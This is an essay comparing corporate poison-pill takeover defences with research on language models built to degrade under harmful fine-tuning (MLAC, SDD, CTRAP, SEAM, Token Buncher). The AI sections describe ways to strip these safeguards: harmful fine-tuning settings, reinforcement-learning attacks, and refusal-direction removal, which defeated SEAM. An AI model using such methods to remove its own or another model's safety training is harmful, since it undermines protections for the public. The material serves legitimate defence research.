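Bidders almost never trigger a poison pill on purpose. Subramanian (2003), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Takeover Defenses*, found no deliberate triggers in the pill's first twenty years. He thought Goldsmith's purchase of Crown Zellerbach came closest, since Goldsmith crossed the threshold but escaped the dilution. This record suggests that bidders fear pills, but they also have other ways to deal with them, which most bidders try first.

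### Selectica and the buyer who crossed the line on purpose

Selectica, a small Californian software company, had not made an annual profit since it listed on the stock market in 2000. By 2008 it had accumulated about $160 million of losses, which American tax law let it deduct from later profits for up to twenty years. At the 35% federal tax rate of the time, those deductions could have saved as much as $56 million in tax, more than double Selectica's market value of roughly $23 million. But they were worth nothing unless Selectica, or a business that combined with it, eventually made a profit.

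A company loses most of this tax benefit if shareholders with 5% or more buy, in total, more than half the company within three years. After a competitor called Trilogy began buying Selectica's shares in the autumn of 2008, Selectica's tax adviser put the total at about 40%.

Trilogy and Selectica had been fighting for years. In the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling on their dispute, *Versata Enterprises, Inc. and Trilogy, Inc. v. Selectica, Inc*, Justice Holland (2010) describes two patent lawsuits that left Selectica owing Trilogy money and several takeover proposals that Selectica's board rejected. In November 2008, Trilogy announced that it held more than 5% of Selectica's shares. The board quickly cut the threshold of its existing pill from 15% to 4.99% to match the tax rule. Shareholders already above that level could buy another 0.5% without triggering the pill.

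Trilogy stopped buying and took legal advice. Its president, Joseph Liemandt, asked colleagues how much they would have to buy to "ruin the tax attributes" that another large shareholder was counting on. The answer was 23%. Liemandt later testified that he had wanted to know how much Trilogy could buy without doing harm. In December Trilogy bought enough shares to raise its stake to 6.7%, knowing that this would trigger the pill.

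Trilogy's finance chief said it triggered Selectica's poison pill to bring "clarity and urgency" to their talks, because the plan gave the board only ten business days to respond. Trilogy wanted Selectica to buy back its shares, repay its debt early, end a licence with an important customer and pay $5 million. The directors offered three times to excuse Trilogy if it would stop buying shares, but Trilogy refused each time. In January 2009 the directors responded with an exchange, the milder method of dilution, which cut Trilogy's stake from 6.7% to 3.3%. Trading in Selectica's shares stopped for a month.

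This cost Trilogy very little. Jones Day's *Selectica Decision Upholds Adoption and Use of 4.99% NOL Rights Plan* (2010) puts Trilogy's whole investment at about $1 million, so halving it cost around $500,000, a tenth of the cash Trilogy was demanding. Selectica argued in court that Trilogy had risked a small shareholding to gain far more as a creditor and competitor. A pill can only take away part of what the buyer has invested in the target. A buyer who crosses a 15% threshold at a $1 billion company has $150 million at risk, far more than Trilogy had in its 6.7% of a company as small as Selectica.

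The penalty did not deter Trilogy, although the pill limited its stake. Cornerstone Research's *Selectica, Inc. v. Versata Enterprises, Inc., and Trilogy, Inc* calls Versata, the Trilogy subsidiary that bought the shares, the first stockholder to trigger a modern pill intentionally. Cornerstone worked for Selectica's side in the case.

Trilogy lost at trial and on appeal. The judges applied the test from *Unocal* and found that the directors had good reason, on expert advice, to think the tax losses worth protecting. Trilogy argued that such a low threshold made it practically impossible to win a proxy contest. The judges disagreed, partly because challengers with less than 5.49% of the shares had won board seats in ten of fifteen contests at very small companies. Selectica's seven largest shareholders also together owned 55% of the company, so a challenger would have had few people to persuade.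 But Holland warned that the ruling did not approve 4.99% thresholds in general.

### Bull-Dog Sauce and the bidder who got paid

Bull-Dog Sauce, a Japanese condiment maker, used its pill against Steel Partners, an American investment fund that held a little over 10% of Bull-Dog's shares. In May 2007 the fund offered ¥1,584 a share for the rest, and it later raised the offer to ¥1,700. When asked about its plans, the fund said it had no experience of running a Japanese company and did not intend to run Bull-Dog.

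Bull-Dog's directors proposed to give all shareholders three warrants for every share they owned, each a right to one new share. Steel Partners could not use its warrants, but Bull-Dog would pay it ¥396 for each one. Shareholders with about 83% of the votes approved the plan (translated ruling in Hansen, *Japan's First Poison Pill Case, Bulldog Sauce v. Steel Partners*). Japan's Supreme Court allowed the plan in August, partly because of that vote and partly because of the payment, which came to ¥2.3 billion, or $19.3 million (*In Japan, Activists May Find Poison*).

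The payment was exactly a quarter of the fund's original offer price because everyone else would end up with four shares in place of one. A share worth ¥1,584 before would therefore be worth ¥396 afterwards. For each share it owned, Steel Partners would keep one worth ¥396 and receive ¥1,188 in cash, making ¥1,584 in total. It lost most of its voting power but no money, at its own valuation of the company. That valuation was 13% to 19% above recent market prices, so the fund arguably came out ahead.

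The day after the ruling, Steel Partners cut its bid from ¥1,700 to ¥425 a share, as Just Food reported. There were now about four times as many shares, so the offer was effectively unchanged. The fund gave up later that month and had sold its remaining shares by the following spring. Bull-Dog had forecast a profit of ¥500 million for the year. After the payment and its legal and advisory fees, it forecast a loss of roughly ¥1 billion.

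Hansen calls the payment greenmail, which means buying off a hostile shareholder. It also undermines the deterrent, as the Corporate Value Study Group, an advisory group to Japan's economy ministry, recognised in 2008. *Takeover Defense Measures in Light of Recent Environmental Changes*, the group's report, argues that an American pill works because a bidder who expects a loss will stop and negotiate, so nobody has to carry out the threat. A bidder who expects compensation has no reason to stop. Directors may also become too willing to use the pill if they think paying the bidder will satisfy a judge. The group recommended that companies pay bidders nothing.

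Compensation made the Bull-Dog pill easier to defend in court but much less of a deterrent to the next bidder. Japanese judges have since relied more on the shareholder vote, the other part of the court's reasoning. *Beyond Anglo-American Models* (Iida, 2025) reports that they will probably block a pill that a board triggers alone but are much less likely to block one that shareholders have approved. Iida, a law professor in Tokyo, has given expert opinions in several of these disputes.

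### Accidental triggers

Some buyers have crossed a threshold by mistake, which is easy to do because plans define ownership so broadly. A shareholder can also cross without buying anything. Suppose the threshold is 15% and an investor owns 14.8 million of a company's 100 million shares. If the company buys back 2 million shares from other shareholders, the investor's stake rises to 15.1%.

Most plans exempt an investor that a buyback pushes over the limit, unless it then buys more shares. They also usually excuse a buyer if the board decides in good faith that it crossed the limit inadvertently, provided it promptly sells enough shares to get back under. This can cover a buyer that miscounted its shares, or one that knew the size of its holding but not the consequences under the plan. Selectica's plan also let the directors excuse a buyer that posed no danger to the tax losses, whatever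 its reason for buying.

So directors can consider why someone crossed the pill's ownership threshold before anyone suffers dilution. The developer of a self-degrading model has no chance to excuse an innocent user before the model degrades.

### Getting the board to remove a pill

A bidder can most easily get past a pill by making an offer the directors will accept. Elon Musk owned about 9% of Twitter when he offered $54.20 a share for the company on 14 April 2022. The next day the board adopted a pill with a 15% threshold. On 25 April it agreed to sell him the company at the price he had offered, about $44 billion in total.

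The pill did not get Twitter's shareholders a higher price. Musk lined up the money in those ten days, which made his offer much harder to dismiss. The pill stopped him from building a controlling stake on the stock market without paying everyone the same price. It may have helped the board get a firm deal for the whole company, but the case is weak evidence that pills make bidders pay more.

A pill can also give a target time to find another bidder. On 27 December 2024 the Japanese motor manufacturer Nidec approached the toolmaker Makino Milling Machine without prior consultation (Ota and Morimoto, 2025, in *Shareholders Rights and Shareholder Activism 2025*), proposing to pay ¥11,000 a share. Makino asked Nidec to delay the start of its tender offer so that rivals could prepare bids. Nidec went ahead in April 2025, and Makino's board responded with a plan, subject to a shareholder vote,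 to issue warrants that would dilute Nidec. Nidec asked a Tokyo court to block the plan, lost on 7 May, and withdrew its bid the next day. In June the investment firm MBK Partners announced plans to bid ¥11,751 a share, almost 7% more than Nidec had offered.

If the directors refuse to negotiate, the bidder can try to replace them. How long this takes depends largely on whether the company has a staggered board, on which only some directors, typically a third, face election each year. With a staggered board, a bidder has to win at two annual meetings to get a majority, which can take up to two years. Subramanian describes three American bids in the mid-1990s, for Younkers, Wallace Computer and Circon, in which the bidder won the first election but still failed to complete the takeover.

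Some boards tried to keep their pills in place even if a bidder won every board seat. Toll Brothers, a homebuilder, had a "dead hand" pill, which only the directors who had adopted it, or successors they approved, could redeem. A shareholder sued, and in July 1998 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case. He reasoned that the company's charter gave no basis for granting some directors more power than others, and that shareholders who wanted a takeover would feel forced to re-elect the existing board.

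Quickturn, a maker of equipment for testing chip designs, used a milder "slow hand" version against a bid from Mentor Graphics. If Mentor's candidates won control of the board, they would have to wait six months before redeeming the pill to let Mentor buy the company. The Delaware Supreme Court struck this down in December 1998. Delaware law gives a company's current directors full authority to manage it, and the judges held that an earlier board could not take away that authority over something as important as a sale.

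These two rulings limit how firmly a board can commit itself to a pill. A threat deters best when nobody can call it off, but Delaware's judges require that newly elected directors be able to cancel a pill. A pill therefore lasts only as long as shareholders keep electing directors who support it. A self-degrading model is closer to a dead hand pill, since its developer cannot disable the mechanism in copies already released.

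The bidder's remaining option is to sue. In 1988 Delaware judges ordered two companies, Interco and Pillsbury, to redeem their pills and let shareholders decide. But Delaware's Supreme Court became more sympathetic to directors over the next few years, and lawyers began to talk about a "just say no" defence, in which a board refuses to redeem.

### How Airgas held out

Air Products, an industrial gas company, tried all of these methods against its competitor Airgas. It publicly offered $60 a share in February 2010, when Airgas was trading at about $44, and raised the offer in stages to $70, which it called its best and final price. Airgas had a pill with a 15% threshold and a staggered board. In September, Airgas shareholders elected all three of Air Products' candidates to the board.

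Air Products had won board seats for these three directors and presumably expected them to argue for a deal. Instead, after hearing from Airgas's bankers, they agreed with the rest of the board that $70 was too low and that the company was worth at least $78.

In February 2011 William Chandler, then Delaware's senior trial judge in company cases, ruled that Airgas could keep its pill. He thought the shareholders had all the information they needed to decide for themselves. But he considered himself bound by the higher court's precedents, which let directors protect shareholders from an offer the directors honestly and reasonably believed was too low. Many shareholders were short-term investors who had bought in after the bid and would probably have accepted $70 a share. Air Products withdrew its offer on the day of the ruling.

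Defenders of pills like this case because the French company Air Liquide agreed in November 2015 to buy Airgas for $143 a share. Shareholders had waited nearly five years for that price, and the American stock market also did well in that time. If they had taken $70 in 2011 and put it in a fund tracking the S&P 500, they would have had about $108, ignoring dividends. On that measure, they did considerably better by holding out.

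Circon's shareholders did worse. U.S. Surgical first offered them $18 a share in 1996, and the board resisted until the bidder gave up in 1998. Later that year Circon sold itself to another company for $15 a share. Individual cases can support either side of the argument, so the averages matter more.

### Whether pills stop bids or raise prices

The early studies looked at share prices when companies announced pills. Ryngaert (1988), in *The Effect of Poison Pill Securities on Shareholder Wealth*, examined 283 announcements that did not coincide with other major news and found a small average fall of 0.34%. The fall was larger, though still small, at 1.51% in the 57 cases where investors were already speculating about a takeover and a pill was most likely to matter.

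Malatesta and Walkling (1988), in *Poison Pill Securities*, found that companies with pills had been less profitable than others in their industries, and that their managers owned unusually little of the stock. This fits the suspicion that pills protect poor managers but does not prove it, because a badly performing company is also a more likely takeover target, and even a good new manager might want time to fix the company.

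Comment and Schwert (1995) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Poison or Placebo?*, which covers 1,577 pills adopted between 1983 and 1991. Takeovers had become much rarer by 1990, and many people blamed pills and new state laws. After allowing for boards' tendency to adopt pills when a bid already looks likely, Comment and Schwert found that pills had not systematically deterred takeovers. They thought the drop had more to do with the economy and tighter credit. They also found that buyers paid higher premiums over the market price for companies with pills. In their view, pills strengthened a target's bargaining position without preventing many deals.

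Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002) argued in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* that researchers had been studying the wrong thing. A pill alone leaves the bidder free to replace the board at the next election, so the strength of the defence depends on how long that takes. They compared targets with and without an "effective" staggered board in 92 hostile bids made between 1996 and 2000. A staggered board counted as effective if the bidder could not get round it by enlarging the board or dismissing directors early.

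| Outcome of the hostile bid | No effective staggered board | Effective staggered board |
|---|---|---|
| Target stayed independent | 34% | 61% |
| First bidder bought it | 34% | 14% |
| Another company bought it | 32% | 25% |

Since almost any target could use a pill, the table in effect compares pills that a bidder could remove after one election with pills that needed two. Needing a second election, which took about another year, more than halved the first bidder's chance of success. Shareholders whose companies stayed independent ended up substantially worse off than those whose companies were sold, and higher premiums in the completed deals did not make up the difference. By the paper's estimate, effective staggered boards cut returns for these targets' shareholders by 8% to 10% overall.

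The sample contains only companies that received a hostile bid. It leaves out those that bidders never approached because the defences looked too strong, and those that quietly used the defences to get a better price in a friendly deal. Subramanian's 2003 study examined 1,692 friendly purchases of American public companies between 1990 and 2002. If strong pills help directors to bargain, premiums should have been higher in states whose laws allow the most powerful pills, such as Pennsylvania and Georgia, and lower in California, where the law supports pills least. He found no statistically significant difference. Premiums also did not rise in Maryland after the state strengthened its takeover defences in 1999.

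He offers the plausible reason that a pill is certain to raise the target's price only if there is one possible buyer, a hostile bid would cost that buyer no more than a friendly one, both sides know the same facts, and the directors and their advisers are loyal to shareholders. Real deals seldom meet all these conditions. If several companies want the target, competition already pushes up the price, and if directors care more about their jobs than about shareholders, they may accept a lower price in return for better treatment of themselves.

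However, this result provides little evidence about whether pills matter at all, because every state in the comparison allowed boards some use of them. A company in California therefore still had considerable defences.

### Why a company without a pill still has one

A board can adopt a pill within hours, without a shareholder vote. Twitter's board took a day. Subramanian therefore says that most companies without a pill have a "shadow pill", and that bidders know it. Coates used the same point in 2000 to criticise much of the earlier research. A study that compares companies with and without pills is comparing boards that have adopted one with boards that could quickly do so, so it might find almost no difference even if pills were an overwhelming deterrent.

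When directors adopt a pill, investors learn that a takeover will be harder, but they may also infer that the directors expect a bid, which tends to raise the share price. The price change that day mixes the two effects. Also, nobody can count the bids that would have happened without pills.

Staggered boards are more useful to researchers than poison pills because a board usually cannot create an effective one quickly. Doing so normally requires a change to the company's charter, which shareholders must approve. Comparing companies with and without staggered boards is still imperfect, since the two groups may differ in other ways that affect takeovers.

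In *The Insignificance of Clear-Day Poison Pills*, Catan (2019) studied pills that companies adopted when no bid was in sight. Earlier researchers had noticed that companies with such pills tended to have lower market values. Catan found that the fall in value generally came before the pill, so the pill could not have caused it. This is what one would expect if formally adopting a pill adds little to the shadow pill a company already has.

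*Shadow Pills, Actual Pill Policy, and Firm Value*, by Cremers, Guernsey, Litov and Sepe, examines the shadow pill, which is a board's right to adopt a pill. States passed laws confirming this right at different times, and the paper compares companies before and after. Company values rose after these laws, particularly for companies that did a lot of research or depended on close relationships with customers and suppliers. One explanation is that employees and business partners will commit more to a company if a new owner is less likely to abandon its plans.

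In a broader review of research on takeover defences, Karpoff and Wittry conclude that the costs and benefits differ between companies and change over a company's life. A young company may need protection while it develops a product that investors do not yet understand, but twenty years later the same protection may mostly benefit its managers. This would help explain why studies that average over all companies have produced such mixed results.

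## Models trained to lose their abilities under harmful fine-tuning

The evidence on self-degrading models comes from experiments in which researchers build a defence into a model and then attack it themselves, whereas economists can study takeover defences through real deals. These experiments can isolate a defence's effect far better than share prices can, but they test it only against the attacks its inventors chose to try.

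A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The loss measures how little probability the model gave to the tokens in the training text. The gradient measures how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The learning rate sets the size of the steps. An attacker can strengthen an attack by raising the learning rate or using a larger number of harmful examples, though too high a rate damages any model.

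Before release, a developer can use the same process to search for weights that work well unmodified but perform badly after an attacker fine-tunes them.

### Removing the attacker's head start

The first version had a narrow aim. Henderson and colleagues wanted an adversary to be no better off with the released model than with a blank one, whose weights are random numbers. Suppose an attacker has *n* examples of a harmful task and tries many ways of fine-tuning each model. The attacker's head start is

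E(n) = max M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max M(f(θᵣ, Dₙ))

Here θ is the released weights, θᵣ the random weights, Dₙ the examples and f a fine-tuning method. M is the score on the harmful task, and "max" means the attacker keeps the best result. If the attacker uses 100 examples and reaches 85% accuracy with the released model but 60% with the randomly initialised one, the head start is 25 points. For an ideal self-destructing model, the head start is zero or less.

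With enough examples, even an untrained model can learn the task, so the released model mainly saves the attacker computing time. Henderson and colleagues defined a second measure for that saving but left it for later work.

Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) trains a model using an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the current model on the harmful task for a few steps. The outer loop then adjusts the original weights to make that fine-tuning less effective, while keeping the model good at a task the developer wants to preserve. The simulated attacker also learns a better learning rate and a better final layer, and it can correct for reversed answers. Without that correction, a model could get the worst possible score on a yes-or-no task by always giving the wrong answer, and an attacker could reverse its answers to get the right ones.

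The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of professional biographies. The aim was to keep the model good at identifying each person's profession while making it hard to fine-tune to identify their gender. Henderson and colleagues replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even an untrained model could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. After 50,000 rounds of MLAC, they gave an attacker fifty attempts to find the best fine-tuning settings, and repeated the search six times.

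The attacker did almost exactly as well with the MLAC model as with an untrained one, however many examples they had. An older method, which removes information from a model without simulating an attack, made no difference. Simulating 16 steps of an attack during MLAC training was enough to hold off attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

This model was small and had only one harmful task to block. It did not destroy itself in the ordinary sense. It could still identify professions well, so an attacker who failed to teach it the harmful task lost nothing else.

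In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that blocking or erasing particular knowledge can't protect a large language model, because the model can use its general ability to relearn it. They applied two methods of erasing harmful knowledge to Llama-2-7B, then fine-tuned the resulting models on 500 harmful examples. Both methods helped at first, but after about 400 steps the models learned harmful material as well as an undefended one. If an attacker relies on the model's general ability to restore harmful knowledge, the defence has to remove that ability too.

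### Good answers to the wrong questions

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SDD* (self-degraded defence), use only an unusual set of training examples to try to make a model lose its abilities under harmful fine-tuning. The examples teach the model to respond to harmful requests with good writing about something else.

The researchers took harmful instructions in 14 categories from a public dataset called BeaverTails and paired each with a random high-quality answer from ordinary training data, making 8,000 pairs. A request for help with bullying a child online might be paired with a short biography of J.K. Rowling. A second model compared the meaning of each question and answer, and the program drew another answer if they were too similar, so that a question about explosives wouldn't be matched with useful chemistry by chance. The researchers then trained the defended model on the pairs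 in the usual way for 500 steps.

Fine-tuning a model on a harmful answer makes that answer more likely and the model's original answer less likely. A normal model would have refused, so the attacker loses only the refusal. A model trained with SDD would have answered in fluent, well-organised prose, so Chen and colleagues expect the attack to suppress the abilities needed to write that way.

This loss of ability isn't an obvious result, because the Rowling biography could become a less likely reply to a question about bullying without the model getting any worse at biographies. Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical argument, but it describes a much simpler kind of model and shows only that, under certain conditions, general ability can fall. The case for SDD therefore depends on the experiments.

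They attacked Llama-2-7B-chat with 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples from a different dataset, AdvBench. Without SDD, the share of replies that got the worst possible harm rating rose from almost nothing to 50%, 80% and 80%. With SDD it stayed at zero, although this figure doesn't count less severe harmful replies. SDD did less well on the plain Llama-2-7B, which has had no chat or safety training. After 100 examples, 18% of that model's replies got the worst rating, compared with 43% without SDD.

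The chat model's general ability also fell sharply. After the attack, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects on which random guessing would get 25%, dropped from 47% to 29%. Its score on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, fell from 33% to 14%.

But Chen and colleagues do not give scores for an undefended model after the same attack, and harmful fine-tuning can damage undefended models too. In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B on harmful answers, and its score on a set of school maths problems fell from 89% to 33%. This was a different model and test, so it can't show how much of the fall in the SDD result came from the attack alone, but some of it may have.

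### A model one step from collapse

Like MLAC, CTRAP (short for "collapse trap") simulates an attack during training. But Yi and colleagues want a more drastic outcome, in which the attacked model repeats one fixed word, such as "error", whatever the user asks.

CTRAP measures how close a model is to predicting one fixed word everywhere, such as "error". Its collapse loss is the average of −log p(e), where p(e) is the probability the model gives to that word at each point in a text. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gives "error" a 90% chance at every point, and about 6.9 if it gives it a 0.1% chance. Training the model to minimise this loss on its current weights would break it, so CTRAP applies the loss to the weights the model would have after harmful fine-tuning.

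Each round of training first calculates the gradient on harmful examples, which shows where an attacker would push the weights. The program then works out what the weights would be after one such step and measures the collapse loss there, on ordinary conversations. The full quantity to minimise is

ℓ(θ; safe data) + λ · ℓ_collapse(θ − α∇ℓ(θ; harmful data); ordinary data)

The first term keeps the released weights θ helpful and safe. In the second, ∇ℓ is the harmful gradient, α is the size of the simulated step, and λ sets how much the trap counts in the loss; α and λ both default to 0.1. Training therefore favours weights that behave normally but would start to collapse if someone took a step in the harmful direction.

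Yi and colleagues compared CTRAP with ordinary safety training on three models. After each attack, a separate classifier measured the percentage of replies that were harmful.

| Model | 100 harmful examples: ordinary training | 100 harmful examples: CTRAP | 500 harmful examples: ordinary training | 500 harmful examples: CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 7.1% | 2.7% | 65.5% | 11.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 13.0% | 2.2% | 52.6% | 30.7% |
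| Qwen2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 36.7% | 1.6% |

Even the ordinary models mostly withstood the mild attack, so it revealed little about CTRAP. Under the strong attack, CTRAP worked very well on Qwen but much less well on Llama, where almost a third of replies were still harmful. CTRAP also did well when the attacker hid harmful examples in a harmless dataset. When a quarter of the examples were harmful, Gemma gave harmful replies 3% of the time with CTRAP and 28% without it.

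The sample replies show the collapse. When asked how LSD is made, an attacked model began to spell out the drug's full name and then repeated "error" until it ran out of space. However, the attack results count harmful replies and do not measure general ability, so it is unclear how useful the attacked Llama model still was. This matters most for Llama because it resisted the least.

The paper is also inconsistent about its central measurement, the collapse loss. By the paper's definition, a collapsing model should have a low collapse loss, and the formula trains for a low value. But the paper reports that the loss rises during an attack and treats this as evidence that the trap has worked. The sample replies suggest that the trap does work, so the mistake may be in how the paper describes or plots the loss.

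CTRAP was designed on the assumption that a company fine-tunes models for its customers on its own servers, where the attacker supplies the data but the company chooses the learning rate. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model can choose both.

### Opposing gradients

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, assume that the attacker has the weights. Their method, SEAM, is meant to arrange the weights so that every fine-tuning step towards harmful behaviour also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

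Imagine a model with only two weights. The gradient of its loss on harmful examples is (3, 4), and the gradient of its loss on benign, or harmless, examples is (−6, −8). These point in exactly opposite directions. An attacker with a learning rate of 0.01 moves the weights by −0.01 × (3, 4), which is (−0.03, −0.04). To a first approximation, the benign loss changes by

(−6 × −0.03) + (−8 × −0.04) = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5

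The harmful loss falls by 0.25, so the attacker has made progress, but the benign loss rises by twice as much. If the benign gradient were (−8, 6) instead, at right angles to the harmful one, the change in benign loss would be 0.24 − 0.24 = 0, and the attacker would learn the harmful task without doing any immediate damage.

This reasoning holds only close to the released weights. Both gradients change as the weights move, so they may no longer point in opposite directions after a hundred steps. Their directions alone also don't determine how much a step raises the benign loss. With a benign gradient of (−0.6, −0.8), the two would be just as opposed, but one step would raise the benign loss by only 0.05.

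SEAM trains the model to minimise a loss with three parts:

L = L_ul + αL_up + βL_sd

The self-destructive loss, L_sd, is the cosine similarity of the harmful and benign gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed, so minimising it pushes the gradients towards opposite directions.

L_ul is the unlearning loss, which is the model's loss on harmful answers with the sign reversed. Minimising it makes the model worse at producing those answers, so an attacker needs more fine-tuning steps, each of which damages the model further. Wang and colleagues dampen this term with a logarithm because it could otherwise wreck the model before any attack.

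L_up, the utility preservation loss, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, using refusals written by GPT-4o. It contains no ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues found that refusals preserved the model's usefulness better than ordinary examples did, apparently because they stabilise the model's representations of harmful requests while the unlearning loss disrupts them.

The weights of the last two parts, α and β, are 1 and 0.01 by default. Wang and colleagues trained on 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails and 4,000 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of general instructions.

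Minimising L_sd exactly requires calculating how the gradients change with every weight, which is impractical for a model with billions of weights. SEAM estimates this change by moving the weights very slightly and recalculating the gradients.

### What happened when its inventors attacked SEAM

The standard attack used 1,000 harmful examples and 250 training steps, with five learning rates. The harmfulness score is a classifier's average estimate, out of 100, that a reply is harmful. The capability score is the average result on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, where guessing scores roughly 25. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, with the attack results averaged over twenty runs.

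| Learning rate of the attack | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Capability, undefended | Capability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 5.0 | 51.6 | 50.8 |
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

Attacks on the undefended model made it very harmful and left it about as capable as before. With SEAM, the mildest attack left a fairly capable model that still refused harmful requests, while the two strongest left a model that performed close to chance. That model's harmfulness score was near zero because it could no longer write sentences. One reply consisted mostly of "to", "the", "a" and punctuation marks.

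The undefended column includes the comparison that the SDD experiment lacked, so the defence clearly causes the loss of capability. Another test links this loss to L_sd in particular. When Wang and colleagues reduced β to a hundredth of its normal value, an attack at a learning rate of 0.0001 succeeded, with a harmfulness score of 67.5 and a capability score of 47.3.

They count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score is above 10 while its capability score is above 30. None of their main attacks on Llama-2-7B achieved this, but three of their other results did:

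- An attack on Llama 3 8B at a learning rate of 0.00005 gave 12.6 for harmfulness and 35.5 for capability.
- An attack on Llama 3 3B at 0.0001 gave 17.5 and 40.4.
- A mild attack on Llama-2-7B gave 11.7 and 49.7, when SEAM had trained on seven of BeaverTails' categories of harm and the attacker used the others.

The paper nevertheless describes SEAM as robust in all three experiments. After the same attacks, these models were still much less harmful than undefended ones, which scored about 78, 77 and 27. But the Llama 3 3B result came from an attack stronger than one the model resisted and weaker than one that ruined it. A real attacker can try many more settings than the five learning rates tested here and keep the best outcome, an assumption built into the formula from Henderson and colleagues.

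Wang and colleagues also tested some obvious ways round their defence. One attack mixed harmless examples with the harmful ones to protect the model's general ability. At the highest setting, the model scored 9.4 for harmfulness and 44.6 for capability, just short of a compromise. Another attack left the model's middle layers unchanged, which reduced the damage but did not make the model much more harmful. The researchers also tried to repair a ruined model, but recovered almost none of its ability.

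One attack did defeat SEAM. Researchers have found that a model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its internal calculations, which anyone with the weights can remove. This attack succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM and 99% against the undefended model. Training SEAM on 500 more varied refusals reduced its figure to 36%. The attack doesn't involve harmful fine-tuning, so it doesn't trigger the loss of abilities built into SEAM. Goldsmith similarly escaped the effect of Crown Zellerbach's pill by avoiding a merger.

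### Attackers who use reinforcement learning

SDD, CTRAP and SEAM are all designed to stop an attacker who trains the model to copy harmful answers. An attacker who uses reinforcement learning needs only the questions. The model writes several answers to each one, a second model scores how harmful they are, and training makes answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely.

Feng and colleagues found that this works better for the attacker. On an undefended Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the share of harmful replies on one set of dangerous requests from 6% to 79%, while the model's score on school maths problems stayed at 89%. Training the same model directly on harmful answers cut its maths score to 33%. The attack took about 50 minutes on two high-end chips.

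Their defence, Token Buncher, works because reinforcement learning needs variety. Suppose the model writes four answers and they score 0, 0, 0 and 1 for harmfulness. The last is above average, so training makes answers like it more likely. If all four answers are the same refusal, they get the same score, and training has no higher-scoring answer to reinforce. Token Buncher therefore trains the model to give nearly identical safe answers to harmful questions by reducing their entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Feng and colleagues prove that as entropy approaches zero, so does the gradient that the attacker relies on.

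Low entropy only helps the model resist the attack, whereas a second part, the Token Noiser, is meant to make the attack damage the model. When the model handles a harmful question, the Token Noiser adds a little random noise to the probabilities of tokens the model would almost never choose. The noise has little effect in normal use. But to get harmful answers, an attacker has to make unlikely tokens more likely, and this amplifies the noise until the model writes gibberish.

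Across three models and four kinds of reinforcement learning, Token Buncher reduced harmfulness after an attack by 52.4% on average, compared with 10.1% for CTRAP. CTRAP did much better against the attack it was built for, which suggests that these defences depend heavily on guessing how the attacker will train. An attacker can also train on harmful answers first and then switch to reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues recommend combining defences against this, and report that Token Buncher and SEAM together made such an attack futile.

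### What legitimate users lose

A self-degrading model is supposed to be as useful to honest users as it would be without the defence. That depends on how well it performs when they download it and how well it learns from their own data.

SEAM made all five of the models its inventors tested somewhat less capable before anyone attacked them.

| Model | Capability, undefended | Capability, SEAM | Loss |
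|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.6 | 50.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.1 | 59.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.9 | 63.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | 54.8 | 51.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.5 | 55.2 | 6.3 |

SEAM substantially weakened Llama 3 8B, which then scored about the same as the undefended Llama 3 3B, a model less than half its size. In return, SEAM cut the model's harmfulness score from 30.7 to 6.7 before any attack. But everyone who downloads the model bears the loss, as in a crown-jewel sale. The paper's main results are for Llama-2-7B, where the loss is barely visible.

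Results from five small models can't show how the cost would change with size. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 300 times as many parameters as Gemma2-9B, the largest model in any of these papers. Wang and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to test SEAM on very large models.

The defence interfered less with harmless fine-tuning. After such training, the SEAM version of Llama-2-7B scored 94.4% at judging whether film reviews were positive, against 94.0% for the undefended model, and 89.7% at sorting news stories by topic, against 90.0%. It did slightly worse on school maths problems, at 17.3% against 18.8%, and slightly better at following general instructions. Its results in medicine and law were within a point of the undefended model's.

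CTRAP's side effects were similar. Averaged over three models, accuracy after harmless fine-tuning rose by 0.7 points on film reviews, fell by 0.7 on news and did not change on maths, although Qwen2-7B lost three points on maths and Gemma2-9B gained about three. CTRAP also makes safety training take 2.8 times as long, but the developer does this only once. SDD's chat model did slightly better on general tests after harmless fine-tuning than before it.

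These tasks are all far from anything dangerous, though, and a false alarm is most likely with data that only looks harmful. Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on 2,000 requests that sound alarming but have innocent answers. SEAM's capability score rose from 50.8 to 52.4, and it wrongly refused safe requests less often than the undefended model did. They also mixed harmful examples into a harmless dataset, and even when a fifth of the data was harmful, SEAM's capability score stayed at about 51 and its harmfulness score below 10. A firm with some offensive messages in its customer records would probably not ruin its model by accident.

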